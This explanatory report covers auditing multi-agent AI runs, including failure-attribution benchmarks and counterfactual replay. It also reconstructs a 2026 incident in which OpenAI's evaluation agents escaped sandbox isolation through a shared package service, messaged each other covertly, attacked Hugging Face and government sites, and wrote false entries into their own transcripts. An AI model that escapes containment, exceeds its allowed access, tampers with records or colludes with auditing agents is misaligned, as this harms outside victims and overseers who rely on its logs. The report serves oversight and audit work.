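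Deleting logs early reduces the risk that they will be stolen, but evidence of a wrong decision often arrives late. Solozobov observes that the outcome of an automated decision may become known only after months, or never. CEN's draft partly addresses this. Where harm would be irreversible, it requires companies to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months.

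Companies can also keep different parts of the record for different periods. Rhodes and Kang's index entries take up about 0.05 kilobytes per run, or roughly 180 megabytes a year at 10,000 runs a day. A company could keep a slightly larger summary, containing the approvals, software versions and hashes, for several years and delete the stored documents much sooner. If a recipient complained about an email two years later, the company could hash the recipient's copy with the random number it had kept. A match would show that the employee had approved this text, even though the company had deleted its own copy.

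## Finding which component caused a failure in a multi-agent run

If a company has kept a complete and protected trace of a failed run, the auditor can see every step but still has to work out which one caused the failure. This is hard when several agents pass work to one another.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well language models can identify the agent and step that caused a multi-agent run to fail. It contains 184 failed runs from algorithm-generated and hand-built teams of agents, according to *DeFA* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the two systems that produced the runs, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human annotators marked the responsible agent in each log and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

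### Three ways to search a log

The benchmark's creators asked a model to find the same agent and step, and tried three ways of showing it the log. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names both. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the decisive error. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give these accuracies for unaltered logs:

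| Search method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Giving the model the whole log produced the best results for identifying the agent at fault and the worst for identifying the step. Even the best method picked the wrong step about three times in four. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent and step scores can diverge because a model may name the right agent but the wrong step by that agent. If the web-browsing agent took 30 of the 50 steps, an auditor who knows only that this agent was at fault still has to work out which of those 30 steps caused the failure.

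### A wrong quote from four agents

In this constructed example, a furniture supplier uses four agents to answer requests for quotes. In April, a customer asks for 300 chairs. The catalogue lists two prices per chair, £40 until the end of February and £46 from 1 March.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for today's price for 300 chairs, less a 5% trade discount |
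| 2 | Lookup agent | Reads both prices in the catalogue and passes on £40 |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 300 × £40, less 5%, as £11,400 |
| 4 | Writer | Sends the customer a quote for £11,400 |

The right amount is £13,110, so the quote is £1,710 too low. The calculator produced the wrong total and the writer sent it, but both handled their inputs correctly. Step 2 is the decisive error, because the quote would have been right if the lookup agent had passed on £46 and the other two had continued as before.

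A more explicit request at step 1, such as "ignore expired prices", might also have prevented the mistake. Under a literal reading of the definition, the coordinator would then be at fault, although it had asked for today's price. The auditor should therefore count a change as a correction only if the original step broke a rule or contradicted information that the agent had.

Suppose the writer's instructions required it to check every price against the catalogue, and it skipped the check. Correcting that omission would also have produced the right quote. Under the definition, the failure is still attributed only to the lookup agent, because its error came first, but an auditor testing controls should also report the skipped check.

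### Newer benchmarks and their answers

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different step, the first failure from which the run never recovers. In one run that both benchmarks label, Who&When marks an error that the coordinating agent got past by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file or path. A method that identified this later step would be scored as correct on AgentRx but incorrect on Who&When.

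Their annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 failed runs. They marked 295 failures in the 44 runs from Magentic-One, nearly seven per run, but only one in each run was the critical failure. Misreading a tool's output, as the lookup agent did, accounted for about a third of critical failures in three of the four groups of runs.

To automate the search, Barke and colleagues built a tool that writes checks from the descriptions of the agents' tools, any policy document and the earlier steps, then applies them to each step. When one agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, for example, the tool recounted them from the shop's data and recorded a contradiction. A model then reads the list of contradictions and chooses the critical step. An auditor can verify the contradictions without trusting the model's choice. Barke and colleagues report that the tool locates the critical step 75% better on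 average than earlier work. A relative gain of that size would raise accuracy from 20% to 35%.

Other projects create failures on purpose because labelling natural ones takes so long. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the location of the fault is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs. *AgenTracer* used replay and injected faults to produce training data for a small model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

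Injected errors can be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. In 310 of them, the injected error was the last step with written reasoning, because the steps after the run resumed had none. Always choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the models they tested without this training lost at most nine.

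AFTraj, a benchmark whose test set mixes 108 injected errors with 55 natural ones, has a related problem. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that reads the words of one turn at a time both scored 50.3% overall, but on the natural failures GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the classifier only 20.0%. The natural failures are closer to what an auditor will see, but there are only 55 of them, so the interval around GPT-4.1's score runs from about 42% to 67%.

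### Why the scores are hard to compare

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Source of the failures | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Agents' own mistakes | Earliest step whose correction would have brought success |
| AgentRx | 170 | Agents' own mistakes | First failure from which the run never recovers |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Injected errors | The step with the injected error |
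| AFTraj test set | 163 | 108 injected, 55 natural | First faulty turn |

There is no single best current result, because the reported results measure different things. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". This is consistent with GPT-4.1's 54.5% on AFTraj's natural failures, and neither result predicts how well a judge would do on a company's own logs.

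Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Some researchers give the judge the correct answer to the original task, which an auditor often lacks. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer, but compares its results with published ones that follow their own papers' protocols. *BLADE* (2026) also withholds the answer and removes data that would reveal where an error was injected. The benchmarks also change. The conference abstract of *AgentRx* gives 115 runs, not 170.

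A method that has learned nothing can also score well under some scoring rules. Xu and Gao tested a benchmark called Aegis (unrelated to the tool-call gate of that name), which asks for the set of faulty agents. On a measure that gives partial credit, a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. On a measure that required the exact set, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that always guessing the last step, or always the first, is a strong strategy on every benchmark it examines. An auditor considering buying an attribution tool should ask how much better the tool does than such a guess.

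People don't always agree on which step caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding tasks, which averaged 120. In about 8% of the coding runs, no two annotators gave the same usable answer. A confident verdict from one person or model reading a long log therefore deserves some suspicion.

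Letting the judge run code and tests, as well as read text, may help. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that does this when investigating failed software tasks. Its best version reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among human annotators. The benefit depended on the model. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to a defect in the task when the agent was at fault, an error that could favor the agent's supplier.

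### Rerunning with one step changed

All these judges infer the cause from a finished log, even when they define a cause by what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this method can't distinguish a cause from something that occurs alongside failure. They cite a study of 150 traces in which verification failures appeared frequently "even in successful runs". If missing checks are common in successful runs, finding one in a failed run is weak evidence of why it failed.

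The alternative is counterfactual replay, in which the auditor restores the system to its state just before a suspect step, changes that step, and lets the run continue. For the furniture quote, the auditor would replace £40 with £46 in the lookup agent's answer and rerun the calculator and the writer. A new quote of £13,110 would support the explanation that the lookup agent's answer caused the error.

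Because agents' outputs are partly random, the auditor has to compare many reruns with the change to many without it. Suppose the lookup agent picks the expired price in seven runs out of ten. Rerunning from before step 2 with no change would give the right quote 30% of the time. An auditor who changed only the greeting in the customer's message and reran once would therefore have a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that the greeting caused the failure. If 19 of 20 changed runs succeed and only 6 of 20 unchanged runs do, the change clearly matters.

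The restored state must also match the original, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed program in place of a model. Tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. The saved states had identical hashes, yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and 20 at the 20% rate. The snapshots omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different moments. Once they saved and restored that position, all 24 matched.

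Comparing the replays with one another would have missed this fault, because all five copies restored from the same snapshot had the same gap and agreed every time. Comparing final outcomes would also have missed it, because the fixed program retried failed calls and always reached the same outcome as the original run. The auditor should therefore compare each step of an unedited replay with the original run before trusting an edited one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a real model does. They found that several existing methods rerun agents, but none includes a report of how closely its replays match the original.

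An agent may also have changed things outside the conversation. If the lookup agent wrote £40 into the order record as well as its message, correcting only the message leaves the wrong price in the record. The auditor has to restore the state from before the write or correct both the message and the record. The auditor should also do the reruns in a test copy of the system, or each one would send the customer another quote.

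The amount of computation also limits replay. To test every step of a 100-step run with 20 reruns each, the system would have to carry out about 101,000 steps, not counting the unchanged runs for comparison. A sensible auditor would use a judge to shortlist a few suspect steps and replay only those. A judge that is right a quarter of the time is useful for this if its shortlist usually includes the true cause.

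Finally, a failure may have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the lookup agent passes on the expired price and the writer also puts the amount in euros instead of pounds. Correcting only one of these errors still leaves a wrong answer, so an auditor who changes one step at a time would wrongly clear both agents. The auditor has to try combinations of changes. Four suspect steps have 15 combinations, and ten have 1,023.

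Benchmarks largely avoid the problem of runs with more than one error. *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only single-error runs in its training data. But 68% of the Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues annotated had at least two failures. Although not all of these failures were independent causes, a judge trained to name one cause may well miss a second.

### What each step relied on

An auditor needs a suspected cause to test by replay, and finding one is easier if the trace shows which information each step used. Nian and colleagues point out that most traces leave the auditor to infer this. In the furniture example, the calculator used £40 after the lookup agent's message, which suggests that the number came from that message. But if the customer's email had also mentioned paying £40 per chair last year, either text could have supplied the number, and the order of the steps wouldn't show which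 did.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record where an agent's information came from, distinguishes links that software can record from links that someone has to infer. A harness can record that an error triggered a retry if the harness started the retry, but it can't directly observe that a model's decision depended on a particular sentence. The survey adds that a missing link between two steps in a graph means that nobody has established a dependency, though one may still exist.

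*TraceCompiler* (2026) accepts a link between an earlier tool result and a later tool call only if it meets four conditions. The value must come from a specific place in the earlier result and have the right type, a search for counterexamples must find none, and no other source, such as the user's message or a default setting, may plausibly explain the value. If £40 had two possible sources, the link would count only as suspected. The auditor could then change the figure in the customer's email to £39 and rerun the calculator to see whether its total changed.

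Such tests work best for values that pass through a run unchanged. If an agent reads three reports and decides that a supplier is unreliable, there may be no copied value to follow. *AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds dependencies from ordinary logs, but states that there is not yet a benchmark with known answers for judging the quality of the result.

The complete input to each model call is therefore among the most useful things to keep. It shows what information the model could have relied on, though not what it actually used. If the expired price is absent from the calculator's input, the calculator can't have copied it from there. CaMeL's labels provide more information, but only for values that pass through its interpreter.

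### What written reasoning is worth

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning seems to explain their actions, and it clearly helps with finding errors. Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from their 311 text-game runs and asked three models to find the faulty step. The models' accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step barely affected the two models tested, which suggests that they used its content rather than a telltale phrase.

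Reasoning helps most when it contains a claim that the auditor can check against the record. In one run, the agent declared a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. The auditor can see that the claim was false without assuming that the agent was honest about its motives.

Finding the step where an error occurred does not explain why it occurred. Who&When Pro caused each error in these runs by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step. If the agent's reasoning mentions only the book, an auditor who reads only that reasoning will conclude that the agent had lost track of its task. The auditor would find the real cause only by checking the prompt.

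The text-game runs may also exaggerate how much reasoning helps. Without the reasoning, Xu and Gao's one-step classifier found 21% of the faulty steps in the text game but 72% in smolagents, a second system that records reasoning. Other log fields evidently contain more of the evidence in some systems than in others.

Evidence also suggests that agents respond to things they are unlikely to mention. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own earlier thoughts and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. So whether a model challenges a claim can depend heavily on where the claim seems to come from, though a model that accepts its own mistake will probably not give this as the reason.

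Reasoning that a model writes before acting can influence its choice of action, because the model reads it while choosing. A confession written afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's, can't have influenced the choice. Even reasoning written beforehand may omit a factor that mattered or include one that didn't, so the auditor should treat it as a hypothesis to test by replay. If the lookup agent wrote that it chose £40 because the customer first got in touch in February, the auditor can remove that date and rerun the step 20 times. If the agent chooses £40 as often as it did with the date included, the date was probably not the reason.

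### When only the final text survives

Sometimes nobody has the log, for example because staff pasted an answer written by several agents into a report, or because a supplier removed the agents' names for privacy. Nian, Cao and colleagues propose implicit execution tracing for these cases. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probability of each token the agent writes. These changes form a pattern that a program with the key can detect over many tokens.

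An auditor who holds all the keys runs a program that moves along the text in short windows and scores how well each window matches each key. The program places a boundary between agents wherever the best-matching key changes. The marks in the text had no significant effect on accuracy in tests with arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

With four to six agents in three arrangements, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, assigned 74% to 84% correctly. Language models that guessed from the text alone scored below 33%.

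*Auditable Agents* also reports a figure of about 21% to 24% once the agents' identities have been removed, but this is a different measure from the 82%. In that test, Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used the keys to restore them, and asked a model to name the agent responsible for the failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the search method, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were intact.

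Without the restored names, the models scored between zero and 4.2%, but naming the right agent is almost impossible when the log contains no names. Random guessing is a fairer comparison, and in a system of four agents, someone who knew their names would guess correctly 25% of the time. Restoring the names also did little to help the models find the step, which they got right 4% to 15% of the time with the names and 3% to 10% without them. The method therefore provides reasonably good evidence of which agent wrote a passage, but very poor evidence of which one caused a failure.

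The company must also set the method up in advance, so that every agent applies its key while writing and the auditor has the list of keys. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the marks, and the method isn't designed to withstand deliberate removal or forgery. *TRACE* (2026) argues that token-level marks don't suit agents' actions and proposes a different kind of mark. Logs store tool calls, not the original tokens, and an agent often has only one sensible tool to choose, which leaves no room for a mark.

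If the furniture supplier had used implicit execution tracing, the auditor might have been able to confirm that the writer agent produced the quote. But the lookup agent would have left no detectable mark, because the email to the customer contained none of that agent's text, only a total calculated from its mistake.

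## Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to reconstruct an incident far larger than the furniture supplier's run of four agents and four steps. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an outside team that OpenAI let into its offices. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws and had not intended them to attack anyone outside the test.

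### The isolation that OpenAI claimed

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The claimed control, in a form an auditor could test, was that no agent could reach the internet or communicate with an agent in another sandbox.

The agents still needed software packages to do their work. OpenAI hosted a package service inside its research network to keep each sandbox from downloading them from public sites. Many sandboxes shared that service, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that many also shared one credential for it by design. In July, agents reached the internet through the package service.

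An auditor could have found this weak point beforehand by drawing the same kind of graph as for the refund agent. Every sandbox has an arrow to the package service, which has to fetch packages from outside, so a path from the agents to the internet remains even if each sandbox's own network block works perfectly. That made the package service the enforcement point, whether or not anybody had designed it as one. It also connected the sandboxes to each other, and Wijk and colleagues understand that its software was not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate.

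The graph would have shown that a single flaw in one service was enough to break the isolation, though it would not have revealed the flaws that agents later exploited in that service, because nobody knew about them yet. According to OpenAI, agents began exchanging messages with each other in May using the credential the company had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but it kept the shared service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The control would still have failed if an auditor had recommended only separate credentials and OpenAI had followed that advice.

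### Five signals in eight weeks

OpenAI's report makes it possible to compare what the company detected with what its staff understood and did:

| Date | Signal | What staff understood | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and saw agents using the package service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
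| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service late the night before | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of the service | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders linked it to an evaluation, but not to Hugging Face | They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert |
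| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up in files that OpenAI had preserved | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The main failure came after detection, when the information either did not reach the people who could have stopped the evaluations or did not persuade them. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI says that on 5 July neither the exchange nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. An auditor who tested only the monitoring tools might well have passed them, since they raised alerts in both June and July.

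How long OpenAI took to realise that its own models were responsible depends on the starting point. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported a delay of at least a week from the first problematic behaviour. On the dates OpenAI later published, the delay was nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July, 23 days from the June alert, and 55 days from the observation in May. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

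OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, and the test mostly addresses detection. A new response rule is more relevant, under which OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August, pausing still depended on people because the company had not finished the software to end an evaluation when nobody responds.

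For an operating test of this rule, the auditor would take every severe alert from a quarter and record when it reached a person, when that person decided, and when the activity stopped. The auditor could also plant alerts, like the planted refund requests in the retailer example, to check whether staff follow the rule.

### Three people, six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and by 16 August they had spent six days there. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

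During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the known intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' shared message store and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three. A closer search by OpenAI found six. The company then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

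For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule: the run had to fall within the period and mention the message store. Some overlapped with the earlier set, giving about 1,300 in total. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and another six only to an agent. They conclude that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the messages. This is likely but not certain, because the confidence interval around 99 out of 100 runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. The transcripts also have gaps, and the investigators estimate that they cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message store.

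The test also samples only from the message store, so it can't reveal agents that communicated elsewhere. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and think these carried a small minority of the messages.

An auditor can use this method in most investigations. It requires two records that the same events should have produced, here messages and transcripts. The auditor draws a random sample from one and looks it up in the other. This case also gives auditors good reason to distrust logs that a company selected by searching for a problem it already knew about, even if the set is large enough to look thorough, as the first one was here.

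In an appendix, the investigators list the dates of their visits and drafts, and what they learned between those dates. Dubach makes a similar case for dated corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, written after both companies' accounts of the incident had changed. Dubach argues that dated corrections preserve what an organisation knew at the time.

### Rebuilding the clock and delegating the reading

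The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in the output of a clock command, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly.

If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160, the method would estimate 14:30 for step 130. But if one of the steps between 100 and 130 had taken 40 minutes, the true time would be about 14:50. The investigators checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions, and found it quite accurate in most cases. It is good enough to show which morning hundreds of agents joined the attack, but it would be weak evidence of which of two agents acted first if they were a few minutes apart.

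Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed much of the data behind an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made some conduct seem more innocent than it was.

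Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but investigating by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. The resulting counts are best read as estimates. An auditor who works this way should record which claims a person has checked against the original transcript, so that readers can give those claims more weight.

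The investigators also could not test explanations by rerunning the agents with one step changed, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but OpenAI could keep a sealed copy as evidence and allow approved reruns in a contained environment.

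### Records outside the agents' reach

About 7% of the transcripts examined contained false entries that agents had caused. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but they cannot rule out subtler false entries. An earlier automated search had missed the problem. Auditors need a second source for an agent's actions that the agent cannot reach, since even a hash chain would have preserved a false entry.

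OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts OpenAI supplied contain false entries, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the graders and monitors read a different record. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. An auditor could resolve the conflict by comparing some of the false entries with the graders' and monitors' records of the same actions.

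Hugging Face's logs provided a second source for part of the incident. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The company reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts support that date.

Comparing the records also identified the attacker. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found in its preserved files. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face's logs alone had not shown who was behind the attack, and OpenAI's July alerts had shown agents misbehaving but no known victim.

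The two sources disagree about the agents' purpose. According to The Decoder's account of the forensic analysis, the agents were trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The transcripts are probably the better evidence, because a victim's logs can show which files an agent opened but not what it wrote while deciding to open them. But Wijk and colleagues' count of motives came from an AI classification that they had no time to inspect closely.

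Hugging Face's logs were not completely safe either, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. An auditor should find out which machine stored each log and whether the agents controlled that machine at the time.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 37-page report gives the full account, from before the attack to the days after it, while the 91-page outside report covers a much shorter period. The following matters were out of scope:

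- the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- whether the agents had attacked other targets that were not a step towards Hugging Face
- how well the safeguards had worked
- how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another

The agreed dates therefore included the responses of 27 June and 5 July, but the agreed questions did not cover them. The outside report cannot confirm what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the evaluation continue, so the table of signals above relies on OpenAI's own account.

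OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version of the report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could say publicly whether the redactions mattered. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, because they can't see the missing material.

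One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the investigation shouldn't be called truly independent. The commenter says that the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and that the company gets good publicity without full scrutiny. The commenter praises the investigators' work and criticizes OpenAI for imposing the restrictions.

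The investigators partly concede this, writing that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Both concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they still stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They accepted the terms because they think early access for outsiders is very valuable and sets a precedent, and no law gave them a right to access.

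The objection applies more strongly to the investigation's scope than to its findings. When the investigators said that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied much more of it, and they used the larger set to find the false entries, a result that did not favor the company. But OpenAI also excluded its own staff's conduct from the investigation, which is what a customer or regulator would most want an outsider to check. The NTSB, by contrast, had the legal authority to examine how Uber's managers supervised their operators.

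Access widened in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators can receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, and that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring. Some of the old limits remain. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI can still withhold material to protect security and intellectual property, and Apollo Research, one of the four, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

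On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents, and the court may be able to ask questions that the investigators could not. TNOnline's *Estado da Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança* quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "totally foreseeable" (in translation). That is an allegation, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety. The state's case may depend heavily on what staff understood in May and June.

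### The Medicare portal and the review of past activity

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but the Australian government apparently learned from OpenAI about an attack on one of its systems. An agent gained access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, reportedly on 18 June. OpenAI's notice to the government is dated 10 September, 84 days later. In *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed all four agencies in June and that the company has since set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

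Those two dates alone don't show how long OpenAI took to discover the access and how long it then took to report it. The dates are clearer for a New South Wales government website, from which agents took non-public historical bushfire data, also in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says OpenAI discovered this access on 29 September and informed the state government after a 48-hour review. So almost all of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access.

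Many contracts set the deadline for notifying a customer by counting from when the supplier discovers an incident. The notice in New South Wales would have met a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, even though the access had happened about three months earlier. An auditor should therefore record the dates of the event, the first alert, the discovery and the notice, and measure each interval separately.

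OpenAI found the New South Wales case during a broad review of its agents' past activity. It has been conducting the review since the Hugging Face incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Zahn describes the notices as covering agents that went too far on the organisations' websites during training and testing, so the total is not a count of break-ins. It is also not directly comparable with California's 80 incidents.

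OpenAI says it has 50 petabytes of records to review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Searching records afterwards for something nobody indexed is evidently expensive, even if keeping them is cheap.

A company could make such a review much less work by keeping a separate list, at the edge of its network, of every outside address that each run contacts. Staff could then search the list for government sites in minutes and read only the transcripts of the runs that had contacted them. The list would miss any site that an agent reached through an intermediary, so it could not fully replace the longer search. Agents also could not alter the list from inside their sandboxes, as long as the machine that kept it was not another service they shared.

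## Who audits, and with whose evidence: a procurement agent

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked for other organisations, but they read transcripts that OpenAI had supplied and analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Calling them simply "independent" or "not independent" would hide most of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, instead give an audit three separate grades from 0 to 3:

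| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's software shares with the audited system | Who could have falsified the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
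| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only before it stores the record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No model or other learned component, and no route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

Grade 3 evidence comes from hardware that can prove to an outsider which program produced a record, but not that the program behaved correctly.

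The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one safeguard. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor still gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of its work. If a company won't disclose which models it uses, the audit gets at most 1 for shared components.

By these rules, the Hugging Face investigation would get about 2 for control and at most 1 each for shared components and evidence. A low grade mainly limits how much readers can rely on a clean result. An adverse finding that others can check, such as the false entries in the transcripts, is useful whoever made it.

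### Three audits of one agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent in a company's procurement department. The agent checks that purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts agree, and reports exceptions. The authors compare three ways of auditing it.

In the self-report, the procurement agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. This report gets 0 on every axis. In the internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent to repeat the matching from the provider's logs. The second agent runs on the same model family and tools, so this audit gets 1, 0 and 1. In the outside audit, a firm that the company pays repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a rule-based program. The procurement agent runs on secure hardware and signs its tool calls. This audit gets 2, 3 and 3.

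They then ask whether each audit could find four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Self-report | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception | No | Perhaps, but the same text may mislead the second agent | Probably |
| A supplier's invoice appears twice, with different payee details | Only if the agent notices | Perhaps, with the same weakness | Yes, by the fixed rules |
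| An operator rewrites the exception log afterwards | No | No | Yes, because the signatures and hashes no longer match |
| The procurement agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | There is no second agent | No | The design removes the shared tools and vendor, though other channels may remain |

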